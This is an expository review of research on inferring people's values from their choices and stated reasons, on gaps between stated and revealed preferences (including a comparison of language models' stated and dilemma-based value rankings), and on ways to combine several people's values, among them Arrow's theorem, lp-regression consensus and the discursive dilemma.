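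Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, combine people's choices with their written reasons. They used a survey in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân in which 1,376 people each divided 100 points among six energy policies, and 876 of them explained at least one of their choices.

To estimate values from choices alone, the program uses a table of which values are relevant to which policies. A value's score is the total number of points a person gave to the policies it is relevant to. In one of the paper's examples, a person divides the points 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20, which gives scores of 100 for cost-effectiveness, 80 for cooperation, 70 for nature and landscape, 60 for leadership and 30 for self-determination. But the table lists cost-effectiveness as relevant to every policy, so it scores 100 and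 always comes first, however anyone divides the points. The choices therefore give no evidence of how much a person values it.

A person's stated reasons can correct this. Suppose the same person explains only why they gave the third policy 30 points, and mentions cooperation but not cost-effectiveness. The program then treats cost-effectiveness as irrelevant to that choice and subtracts the 30 points from its score, which falls to 70, so cooperation moves into first place. Liscio and colleagues justify the subtraction with the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that people who value something treat it as a reason when they deliberate. That is plausible, but people don't always write down every reason, and may leave out a value because it seems too obvious to mention.

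Two judges read participants' choices and reasons and said which of two values mattered more to each person. They agreed in only 122 of the 269 comparisons that both made. On those 122, a program that combined choices and reasons matched the judges 2.64 times as often as one that used choices alone. A program that used only reasons did almost as well as the combination. But the judges had read the reasons and may have trusted them more than the choices, which would favour any method that gives reasons more weight. The participants never said whether the rankings were right.

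The program is also meant to ask people about disagreements between their choices and the reasons they give. It ranks each person's values once from their choices and once from their reasons, and starts with the people whose two rankings differ most. It asks them whether it interpreted their reasons correctly. If it did, the disagreement is real, and the person can reconsider the choice or explain it further.

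Liscio and colleagues simulated the answers from labels that annotators had already given to the reasons, and so far nobody has asked the people themselves. Choosing whom to ask by how much their two rankings disagreed worked no better than choosing at random. One likely explanation is that the program mostly picked people who had written very little. Their reasons left most values tied, which put the two rankings far apart even though they did not really conflict.

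A program could instead look for questions whose answers would change what it does. It could ask the driver who seems to care a little about sustainability whether they would accept five more minutes on the road to save fuel. One honest answer might settle this, which no number of ordinary journeys would do while the fast roads also use the least fuel.

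## How far stated values and choices diverge

A driver who says they would accept five more minutes on the road to save fuel may take the fast route anyway. Most studies find that people's stated values only partly predict their choices, which suggests that a program can learn something by asking people what they value but can't rely on their answers alone. The studies measure the gap in such different ways that their figures are hard to compare.

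### Questionnaires and everyday behaviour

Psychologists often pick behaviours that should express a value (for tradition, one is celebrating religious holidays) and ask people how often they do them. They then correlate the answers with how important people say the value is. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, found strong correlations for stimulation and tradition, moderate ones for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and marginal ones for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence.

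Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms explain the difference. For example, people expect nearly everyone to help their friends, so even those who care little about benevolence still help. Few people feel any pressure to go skydiving, so those who go probably want the excitement.

Research usually finds weak to moderate correlations between values and behaviour, according to *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* by Lee, Bardi and colleagues. For example, suppose the correlation is 0.3 and both measures follow a bell curve. If we pick two people at random, the one who rates the value higher will also do more of the behaviour about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the value and the behaviour were unrelated.

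Lee and colleagues found that a value is more strongly related to behaviour among people who rate it as highly important. This held even for behaviour that circumstances restrict, such as how much people spend on clothes and shoes. Lake, Sneddon and colleagues, in *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?*, found the same pattern for behaviour one and two years later in samples of 2,333 to 3,135 Australian adults. A modeller can therefore rely more on the values a person considers most important than on the others to predict behaviour.

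Measurement error makes all these correlations look weaker than they are. Schwartz's 40-portrait questionnaire has an average reliability of 0.64. If the measure of behaviour is equally reliable, a true correlation of 0.6 will appear as 0.38. Another questionnaire might not do better. In *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, the revised version of Schwartz's questionnaire was the best of three measures at predicting three types of behaviour.

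Other errors can make values and behaviour look more closely matched than they are. In most of this research people report their own behaviour, so someone who wants to seem devout can exaggerate both how much they value tradition and how often they observe it. In *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) reduced memory errors by contacting 374 people seven times a day for a week. Each time, people said what they had been doing for the last 15 minutes and how important nine values were to them while they did it. Across the 9,416 reports, values were related to activities in ways that made sense, but people may still have rated highly the values that made an activity look good.

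Correlations can also miss the influence of values. Skimina and colleagues describe work by Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues on behaviour that different people engage in for opposite reasons. One employee may stay late to get promoted and another to help a colleague. Achievement and benevolence are opposites on Schwartz's circle, so the two patterns can cancel out and make staying late seem unrelated to either value.

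### Hypothetical and real payments

Economists can measure the gap more directly by asking some people what they would pay for something and making others actually pay. In 2005 James Murphy and colleagues combined 28 studies of this kind. The median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35, although some found much larger ratios.

If people overstate what they would pay by 35% for everything, the error may not matter to a modeller. Someone who would really pay €10 for privacy and €20 for safety would say €13.50 and €27, so safety would still be valued at twice as much as privacy. But if people exaggerate more for values that sound admirable, the model will give those values too much weight.

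### Choices in written dilemmas

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared answers to a questionnaire with choices in concrete situations. They built a dataset, VALACT-15K, from 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit. Language models wrote actions that express each of Schwartz's ten values, and every question offers four actions that each express a different value. In one question, a separated father plans to take his young son to his new partner's house without consulting the boy's mother. She can insist on being consulted, propose a meeting about their earlier agreement, focus on the fun her son will have, or appeal to family traditions.

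The researchers recruited 55 people born and living in the United States and kept the 47 who passed enough attention checks. These people completed the 40-portrait questionnaire and then answered about 107 of the multiple-choice questions. The importance people gave each of the ten values in the questionnaire had a correlation of 0.41 with how often they chose that value in the multiple-choice questions.

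It isn't entirely clear whether this describes individuals. Huang and colleagues calculated two profiles for each person, but they report the 0.41 among correlations between average profiles. It therefore seems to mean that the values the group rated highest were only loosely the ones it chose most often. This is a different question from the one in the psychological studies, which ask whether people who rate a value higher than others do also act on it more. An invented example with two people shows how the answers can differ:

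| | Benevolence rating | Benevolence chosen | Security rating | Security chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 6 | 20% | 3 | 30% |
| Second person | 5 | 10% | 4 | 40% |
| Average | 5.5 | 15% | 3.5 | 35% |

The first person rates benevolence higher and chooses it more often than the second person does, while the second rates security higher and chooses it more often than the first. Yet on average the two rate benevolence above security but choose security more often. This could happen if the actions written for security were better advice than those written for benevolence.

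Something similar may have happened in the study. The average choices of the 47 people correlated at 0.99 with those of ten language models. People and models may share the same priorities, but they may instead have agreed on which actions were sensible, whatever values those actions expressed. With only ten values to compare, the 0.41 correlation is also very uncertain. By the usual formula, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8.

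Each participant saw five scenarios twice, with the options in a different order the second time, and they gave the same answer 69.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This inconsistency could explain a good part of the gap if the 0.41 describes individuals, but not much of it if the 0.41 is a group figure, because random changes by 47 people largely cancel out.

Huang and colleagues call the values chosen on their questionnaire "enacted", but nobody carried out the choices. A respondent who chooses to arrange a meeting with a former partner, for example, gives up nothing and upsets nobody. The study compares general statements with specific ones, so it can't show how far either is from real behaviour.

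### The price of privacy

Privacy is the best-known case of a gap between what people say and what they do. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 90% of respondents said they were highly concerned about privacy. Almost 90% also agreed to give their full name and address in exchange for a loyalty card, so most respondents must have done both.

Choices don't give a consistent price for privacy either. In an experiment by Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein, people wanted 5.47 times as much money to let their information become public as they would pay to keep it private. For other goods the ratio is typically about 2.92. This gap is between two valuations, not between a statement and a choice, so it is also a problem for methods that replace questionnaires with observations of what people pay. A program that estimated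 the value of privacy from people's sales of their data would get a figure several times higher than one that used their purchases of protection.

People may value privacy a lot and still disclose personal data because they don't know what will happen to it or whether disclosing it will hurt them. Cofone argues for this explanation over the common one, which is that people are tempted to give up privacy for a small immediate reward and regret it later. In one survey, 67% of American adults said they understood little or nothing about what companies do with their data.

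Cofone tested the two explanations with 357 people, who could choose between a $5 Starbucks voucher and a $7 one. If they chose the $7 voucher, a website would publish their name and favourite drink. They could choose immediately or wait a week for more information about the website. Someone who fears temptation should want to commit to the private $5 voucher early, and someone who is uncertain should want to wait.

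| Version | Chose private voucher now | Chose $7 or $6 voucher now | Waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra cost | 25.2% | 52.9% | 21.8% |
| Waiting costs $1 | 20.3% | 65.3% | 14.4% |
| Choosing now costs $1 | 10.0% | 29.2% | 60.8% |

Cofone concludes that people value flexibility more than commitment, mainly because charging them for choosing early changed their behaviour much more than charging them for waiting. But when there was a charge for choosing early (the last row), waiting also paid a dollar more, so people who cared only about money had a reason to wait. The share who waited rose by 39 percentage points in that version. A charge for waiting couldn't have lowered the share by that much, because it began at 22%.

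A fairer comparison is between the 14.4% who gave up a dollar to wait and the 10% who gave up a dollar to commit to privacy. The difference favours the uncertainty explanation, but in groups of about 120 people it could easily be due to chance. Some of the 10% may have just wanted to finish. The explanation is plausible, but this experiment supports it only weakly.

### Feeds ranked by engagement or by stated preference

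Social media companies infer what people want largely from what they click, like and share. Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm showed its users with the most recent posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm showed more angry and hostile political posts, and users did not say they preferred the political posts it selected. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences reduced the hostility, but it may also have favoured posts from the user's own political side.

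Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight similar posts and divided ten coins among them according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources but didn't engage with them more.

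Participants had ten coins to divide among eight posts. The researchers counted a gap when someone engaged with a kind of low-quality post to which they had given at most one coin. Of the 38 people who reached this stage, 34 met this definition. But the average was only 1.25 coins per post, so someone who spread the coins almost evenly could be counted as rejecting posts they had treated like the rest. The 34 may therefore include people whose statements and behaviour did not conflict.

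Kim and colleagues interviewed only people who showed a gap between their stated values and their choices, and analysed 20 interviews. They asked each participant to design a feed from 15 Facebook posts for one of three fictional users, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. The feeds resembled a ranking by engagement less than random feeds did, and they put more trustworthy sources at the top. They also mixed political viewpoints about as much as the engagement ranking did, so Milli and colleagues' concern about one-sided feeds didn't apply here.

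This comparison provides little evidence of how far any participant's own choices diverge from their stated values. The engagement ranking came from other people's reactions on Facebook, and participants were choosing what somebody else should see. One liberal participant kept conservative sources because the fictional user would want them. Two others deliberately ranked posts the way a company would if it wanted to keep people on its site. Designing a feed for somebody else can show what people think is right, but it may not predict which feed they would enjoy or keep using.

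### The gap in language models

Researchers have found similar gaps in language models. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced AIRiskDilemmas, a collection of dilemmas, and used it to rank 16 values by models' choices. They also asked two models directly which value in a pair mattered more. The correlation between the stated ranking and the ranking from the dilemmas was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly, but their choices in the dilemmas ranked it first.

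With 16 values, chance is an unlikely explanation only for correlations beyond roughly ±0.5, so the rankings from statements and from choices look unrelated rather than reversed. The rankings from choices were more consistent, at 0.762 against 0.550 for Claude and 0.692 against 0.629 for GPT-4o, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, Chiu and colleagues measured the consistency of statements across five wordings and the consistency of choices across five settings, such as healthcare and education. The rankings from choices may be more consistent partly because each one averages over many dilemmas.

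In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) found that small changes to a scenario often changed a model's choice. But some of their comparisons involve two different questions. For example, they first ask whether people in general put physical attractiveness above financial success when choosing a partner. They then tell the model that it is Peter, who earns $80,000 a year, and ask which of two women he likes. Different answers to these questions can be consistent, because Peter's preferences may differ from most people's.

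### Four readings of the gap

Suppose a member of the team with the video link says in a survey that privacy is very important, but leaves the clear picture on all day. There are at least four ways to interpret this, and they give a modeller different advice:

| Reading | What happened | What to trust | What would favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting | The member exaggerated to make a good impression | Choices, preferably private ones | The rating falls when the survey is anonymous |
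| Weakness of will | The member means to blur the picture but never does | Considered statements | The member regrets leaving it clear and welcomes a setting that is hard to undo |
| Different questions | The member values privacy in general, but doesn't mind these colleagues watching | The answer that matches the decision | The gap closes when the survey asks about this camera and these colleagues |
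| Construction on the spot | The member had no settled view before the survey or the choice | Neither answer alone | Irrelevant changes, such as the order of the options, change the answer |

Misreporting could explain the results of the payment studies, since people can easily overstate their generosity when they don't have to pay. But social pressure can also affect choices. Bardi and Schwartz's explanation is that norms make people act on values they don't hold strongly. For example, a team member may leave the camera on during a video call only because the manager does. A modeller who switches from surveys to observation may therefore replace one kind of social pressure with another.

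The feed study seems to support weakness of will as an explanation, but its design made impulsive behaviour likely. Participants had a minute to react to the posts, with a timer on the screen and instructions to follow their instincts, whereas dividing coins encouraged them to think. Letting people browse for as long as they liked would test this. If they then engaged mostly with reliable sources, haste would explain much of the gap. Asking people to pay for commitment, as Cofone did, is a less sensitive test of weakness of will because it detects only those who know they give in to temptation.

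The third reading has the most support, because nearly all these studies compare a general statement with a specific choice. The main exception is the payment studies, where the statement and the choice concern the same purchase and the typical gap is fairly small. Cofone's explanation of privacy also fits, because how much privacy matters is a different question from whether it is safe to publish one's favourite drink.

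Skimina and colleagues similarly distinguish value traits, a person's general priorities, from value states, what matters to the person during one activity. Somebody can value benevolence highly without thinking about it while filling in a tax return. States can also vary with company. In *Value Faces*, a program predicted which relationship a new conversation came from, using only the values it had inferred from people's chats, and its odds of being correct were twice those of chance. The differences it found between relationships also tended to match those the 18 participants had reported beforehand. If a person's profiles from two relationships are both accurate, neither shows the person's real values more than the other, and the modeller should use the one that fits the decision.

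There is good evidence that people construct some preferences on the spot. When Acquisti and his co-authors offered people a choice between a $10 gift card and a less private $12 one, 57.8% chose the $12 card when it was listed second, and 73.3% chose it when it was listed first. A settled view of privacy would probably not depend on the order of the options. For values like this, a model should store a range of weights instead of a single number.

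The values people call highly important predict their behaviour two years later, so people can't be making up all their values as they go. They probably have settled views about a few values and improvise about the rest. Researchers could test this by asking people to rate the importance of privacy, then months later giving them a choice about privacy and varying the order of the options. The order should matter least to those who rated privacy highest.

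Armstrong and Mindermann proved that many combinations of values and mistakes fit the same choices, so watching the team member for longer wouldn't show which reading is right. A sensible first step is to ask whether the member minds these colleagues seeing a clear picture. If not, there was no conflict to resolve. If so, the program can offer to blur the picture automatically from now on. A member who accepts and leaves the setting alone probably just needed the help. If the member keeps switching back to the clear picture, that is a good reason to doubt the survey answer.

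## How several people's values can be combined

The team shares one video link, so a program that knew exactly what each member values would still have to settle on one camera setting. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, divide the whole task into three steps:

1. **Identification:** find out which values are relevant to the decision.
2. **Estimation:** work out how each person ranks those values, from their choices and the reasons they give.
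3. **Aggregation:** combine the individual value systems into one for the group.

Each step uses the results of the previous one, including any mistakes. Liscio and colleagues imagine a woman named Amber who takes part in an online consultation on Covid-19 rules. The program's estimate of her values differs greatly from the group's. The list of values may lack something she cares about, the program may have misinterpreted what she did, or it may have combined everyone's values badly. The mismatch alone doesn't show which of these happened, so Liscio and colleagues want a software agent to ask her. They add that researchers have hardly studied how the choice of values affects the later steps.

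If a program overrates privacy for some people and underrates it for others, combining their estimates partly cancels the errors, but an error shared by every estimate remains. In the energy survey from Súdwest-Fryslân, each estimate starts from a table that favours cost-effectiveness, and is then corrected using the person's written reasons. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) combined 795 of these corrected rankings, and cost-effectiveness still had the best average position. Some of that lead may come from the table rather than the residents, and the rankings alone can't show how much.

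### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

The obvious way to combine rankings is to vote. Suppose three people rank three values:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | Liberty | Equality | Security |
| Noah | Equality | Security | Liberty |
| Omar | Security | Liberty | Equality |

Mia and Omar put liberty above equality, Mia and Noah put equality above security, and Noah and Omar put security above liberty. These three majorities form a cycle, so they don't rank the values for the group. If the group votes on two values and then votes between the winner and the third, the value that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result.

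The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. Take any rule that turns the rankings of two or more people into a total, transitive ranking for the group. If there are at least three things to rank, the rule can't meet all of these conditions:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives an answer for every combination of individual rankings. |
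| Pareto | If everybody ranks A above B, the group does too. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B. |
| Non-dictatorship | Nobody's strict preferences automatically become the group's. |

One proof uses the cycle itself. Call a set of people decisive if the group ranks A above B whenever all of them do, whatever everyone else thinks. By the Pareto condition, all the people together are decisive. The proof then shrinks this set:

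1. Split a decisive set into two parts. Give the first part Mia's ranking, the second part Noah's, and anyone outside the set Omar's.
2. Both parts put equality above security, so the group does too.
3. If the group puts liberty above security, it agrees with the first part against everybody else.
4. If it doesn't, equality must also rank above liberty, and there the group agrees with the second part against everybody else.
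5. By independence, the part that prevailed will prevail on that pair again, however people rank the third value. A further argument extends this to every pair, so that part is decisive by itself.

Repeating the split eventually leaves one decisive person, who is a dictator.

Many familiar rules violate independence. Under one such rule, each person gives 2 points to their first value, 1 to their second and 0 to their third. If three people have Mia's ranking and two have Noah's, equality beats liberty by 7 points to 6. If the two people with Noah's ranking then move security to last place, liberty beats equality by 8 to 7, although nobody has changed how they rank liberty against equality.

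Sometimes people's rankings have a pattern that prevents majority cycles. In the camera example, no one who accepts the scores ranks the blurred picture last, whatever weight they give privacy. A cycle can occur only if each option comes last for somebody, so majorities among these people can't form one.

### One person with several values

Nothing in the proof requires the rankings to come from different people. They could equally come from one person's values, each of which ranks the options. In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May reported an experiment in which 62 students chose between imaginary marriage partners, two at a time:

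| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| Y | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| Z | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

The partners rank X, Y, Z by intelligence, Y, Z, X by looks, and Z, X, Y by wealth. These rankings follow the same pattern as those of Mia, Noah and Omar. Seventeen students preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, as if they had chosen from each pair the partner who was better in two of the three respects.

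Among one person's values, a dictator is a value whose ranking decides between any two options it doesn't rank equally, like safety with absolute priority at the factory. Some people may accept that more readily than a dictator among citizens. They may also reject the first condition, since one person's values might never produce the combinations of rankings that cause problems. But a machine that has to handle unforeseen options can't assume those combinations won't occur. If it has only a ranking of the options for each value, it has to violate one of Arrow's conditions.

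### What comparable scores would require

A weighted sum avoids Arrow's impossibility result because it uses numerical scores, which carry more information than rankings. When all the scores describe one person's values, swing weighting can match the weights to the scores, because the same person compares the changes from worst to best on each criterion.

Cardinal scores aren't enough to combine several people's values unless the scores can be compared between people. Suppose Mia gives the clear picture 10 and the blurred one 0, while Noah gives them 0 and 6. The clear picture has the higher total, 10 to 6. But a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function has no fixed unit, so doubling Noah's numbers represents the same preferences, and the blurred picture then wins by 12 to 10. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds if everyone has cardinal scores but the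 scores can't be compared between people.

To add the scores, somebody would have to compare how much the change from a blurred to a clear picture matters to Mia with how much the reverse change matters to Noah. To protect the person who is worst off, they would instead have to compare levels, by judging whether Mia is worse off with the blurred picture than Noah is with the clear one. Swing weighting doesn't help with either comparison, because no one person experiences both sides of it.

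There are substitutes, but each has a built-in assumption. Rescaling everyone's scores to run from 0 to 1 assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, even if Mia hardly minds being watched and Noah is terrified of it. Asking people how much they would pay gives richer people more influence. Ratings on a shared questionnaire depend on how each person uses the scale. Rescaling is probably the easiest to defend, but as a way of treating people equally, not as a measurement of what they have at stake.

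### From the majority to the person furthest away

Another approach treats aggregation as a problem of distance. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, look for the consensus *x* that minimises

U*ₚ* = (*s*₁|*x*₁ − *x*|*ᵖ* + *s*₂|*x*₂ − *x*|*ᵖ* + … + *s*ₙ|*x*ₙ − *x*|*ᵖ*)^(1/*p*)

Here *x*ᵢ is a number from person *i*'s value system, such as the weight they give to privacy, and *s*ᵢ is that person's influence. The method is called ℓ*ₚ*-regression, and *p* can be any number from 1 upwards. A higher *p* makes large distances count for more, so the consensus moves towards the people furthest from it.

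Suppose three team members have equal influence and give privacy weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The last column applies the consensus to the original camera scores:

| *p* | Consensus | Total distance | Largest distance | Camera setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 (the median) | 0.70 | 0.60 | Clear |
| 2 | 0.47 (the mean) | 0.87 | 0.43 | Blurred |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.38 | Blurred |
| ∞ | 0.55 (midway between the extremes) | 0.95 | 0.35 | Blurred |

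Lera-Leri and colleagues call *p* = 1 utilitarian and *p* = ∞ egalitarian. The names are misleading because the formula measures how far the consensus is from people's weights, not how well the result serves them. For example, moving the consensus from 0.3 to 0.4 would not change the camera setting, but moving it the same distance from 0.4 to 0.5 would.

The choice of *p* also affects whether people can gain by exaggerating. If the member at 0.9 claims a weight of 1, the median stays at 0.3, but the midpoint rises to 0.6. At that weight, turning the camera off ties with the blurred picture. Liscio and colleagues warn that one false report can significantly change an egalitarian consensus.

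In their main example, Lera-Leri and colleagues combined the value systems of 34 European countries. They measured each country's preference for religiosity over permissiveness by the share of its people who call religion important. With countries weighted by population, the consensus preference for religiosity was 0.444 at *p* = 1, 0.495 at *p* = 2, 0.521 at *p* = 3 and 0.580 at *p* = ∞. Permissiveness therefore ranks first up to *p* = 2, and religiosity from *p* = 3.

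At *p* = ∞, the influence weights drop out of the formula, so the consensus is the midpoint between the Czech Republic (0.22) and Georgia (0.94), and Germany and France have no effect on it. Lera-Leri and colleagues offer the example only as an illustration, but 0.94 measures the share of Georgians who find religion important, not how strongly Georgians prefer religion to permissiveness.

No value of *p* is right for every decision. *Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) recommends a high *p* when a decision matters greatly to a minority, such as whether a city should replace stairs with ramps. A longer draft of the same paper, *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025), also considers a small group that only wants to sabotage a public budget, and suggests *p* = 1 in that case. The formula can't distinguish these minorities, because a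 high *p* gives more influence to anyone far from the consensus, so someone has to decide beforehand which outliers deserve it.

### When the same word means different things

People who rank values may mean different things by the same value, unlike voters in an election, who all rank the same candidates. Abia Alonso and colleagues give the example of security, which to some people means gun control and to others means having a gun to defend themselves. If both groups rank security first, a consensus that also ranks it first would seem to have everyone's support but would give no guidance on guns.

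Lera-Leri and colleagues therefore aggregate meanings as well as priorities, in two separate calculations. Each person scores how far each action promotes each value, and the program finds a consensus score. But separate calculations lose the connection between what each person means by a value and how much that person cares about it. In this invented example, two people judge a stricter gun law. They give their remaining weight to thrift, which the law doesn't affect.

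| | Weight of security | Law's score on security | Person's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.9 | +1 | +0.9 |
| Second person | 0.3 | −1 | −0.3 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0 | +0.3 |

Averaging the two totals gives the law +0.3. Multiplying the average weight by the average score gives 0.6 × 0 = 0, which no longer reflects that the first person cares much more.

The loss is greater in the Dutch survey, which records only whether a person considers a value relevant to a policy (1) or not (0). At *p* = 1, the consensus was 0 for every value and policy, because no pairing had majority support. The highest support was 45.2%, for the pairing of leadership with a policy in which the municipality takes charge. At *p* = ∞, every entry was 0.5, because each pairing had at least one supporter and one opponent. Neither consensus could help anyone choose between the policies. The mean preserves the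 percentages, so it is the most useful of the three for yes-or-no data.

Abia Alonso and colleagues would average people's meanings only when they differ slightly. For larger differences, one of their suggestions is to split the word, for example into public security and personal security. The disagreement about guns then becomes an ordinary difference in priorities, which a program can aggregate. Splitting the word seems the best remedy, although it means returning to the first step of the pipeline to re-estimate everybody's priorities. The longer draft also suggests leaving out any value whose meanings differ too much, but that could remove the value people are arguing about.

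People could also agree on what a value means before anyone aggregates their priorities, as Osman and d'Inverno expect communities to do. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that value systems are easier to compare when everybody uses the same definitions. Abia Alonso and colleagues cite research in which discussion helped people agree on the concepts at issue even when they didn't agree on the answer. But discussion can also push a group towards conformity or extremes, and in a dispute about guns, choosing a definition of "security" already settles much of the disagreement in one side's favour.

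### Several agreements instead of one

When people fall into distinct camps, a single consensus may represent none of them. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that can find several agreements instead. Each person has a value system and a limit on how far they will concede. The program links two people if the difference between their value systems is within both of their limits. It then gradually moves each person's value system towards those of the people they are linked to, while also pulling it back towards where it started. Links form or break as the value systems change, and each group that remains connected ends up with one shared value system.

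Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tried this on 876 participants in the Dutch survey, who formed 45, 8, 3 or 1 groups depending on the limits. The researchers prefer the 8 groups, which fit people nearly as well as the 45. Making the region a major energy supplier for the Netherlands came first in one of the 8 groups and last in another, which a single consensus would have hidden. Billhardt (2026) also uses clustering, to learn what values mean and how different groups prioritise them in sequences of decisions.

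Part of the better fit comes from using smaller groups, which can always match their members more closely, and a group of one matches perfectly. The researchers calculated the limits from the distances between participants, so nobody has yet asked people how far they would concede. The program checks how far linked people are from each other, but not how far each has moved from their starting point, so a long chain of small compromises could take someone further than they agreed to go.

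The method also gives more influence to people with lopsided priorities, because it divides each person's distance from the consensus on each value by one minus their weight for that value and squares the result. If the three team members had limits wide enough to form one group, the member at 0.9 would have about 2.5 times the influence of the other two combined. The consensus would be 0.71, and the camera would be off, although two of the three want the clear picture. Narrower limits would put the member at 0.9 in a separate group, but the team would still have only one video link. Having several agreements helps most when each group can have its own policy, as when a municipality treats its districts differently.

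### Combining decisions instead of values

A group could combine people's judgements about what to do instead of their values. One team member may want a blurred picture for privacy and another because of a slow connection, and they can agree on the setting without agreeing on a value or its meaning. People also find concrete options easier to judge than abstract priorities.

However, a group that combines only decisions may be unable to give consistent reasons for them. Suppose Mia, Noah and Omar agree that the factory should install a monitoring system only if it both improves safety and respects privacy:

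| | Improves safety? | Respects privacy? | Install it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Noah | Yes | No | No |
| Omar | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority can accept both conditions for installing a system and still reject the system. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved a theorem like Arrow's for such judgements, so a better voting rule won't remove the problem in general. Votes on three or more options can also form cycles, as votes on values can.

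Votes show only what the people who cast them prefer among the options on the ballot. About 6.5% of Parisians voted in the city's 2023 participatory budget, in which residents choose projects for public money. Studies have found that low turnout in such votes favours wealthier citizens. Abia Alonso and colleagues want to correct for this with a model of the whole population's values. They cite a study by Serramia and colleagues that identified budgets that satisfied both voters and non-voters well. This approach works only if the model is accurate, but people's stated values predict their choices rather loosely.

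The main proposal from Abia Alonso and colleagues combines the two approaches. Under "minimal decision divergence", a program would search for the group value system whose decisions differ least from those that each person's own value system would produce. The group could then apply these values to new options, and the values would have been chosen based on the decisions they lead to. The researchers have not yet built such a method, and they expect it to need a lot of computation when there are many possible decisions.

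Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues say that their limits on concession implement this principle, but those limits apply to weights and scores. Two members who give privacy weights of 0.43 and 0.46 want different camera settings, while two who give weights of 0.1 and 0.4 want the same one, so a program that follows the principle has to compare the settings themselves.

For a single choice among known options, voting is simpler than combining people's values and avoids most of the trouble with meanings. A machine that will face new options needs a model of the group's values, and researchers could test one with the Dutch survey. They could estimate residents' values from their answers about five of the six policies, combine the estimates, and check whether the result predicts how many points the residents gave the sixth.
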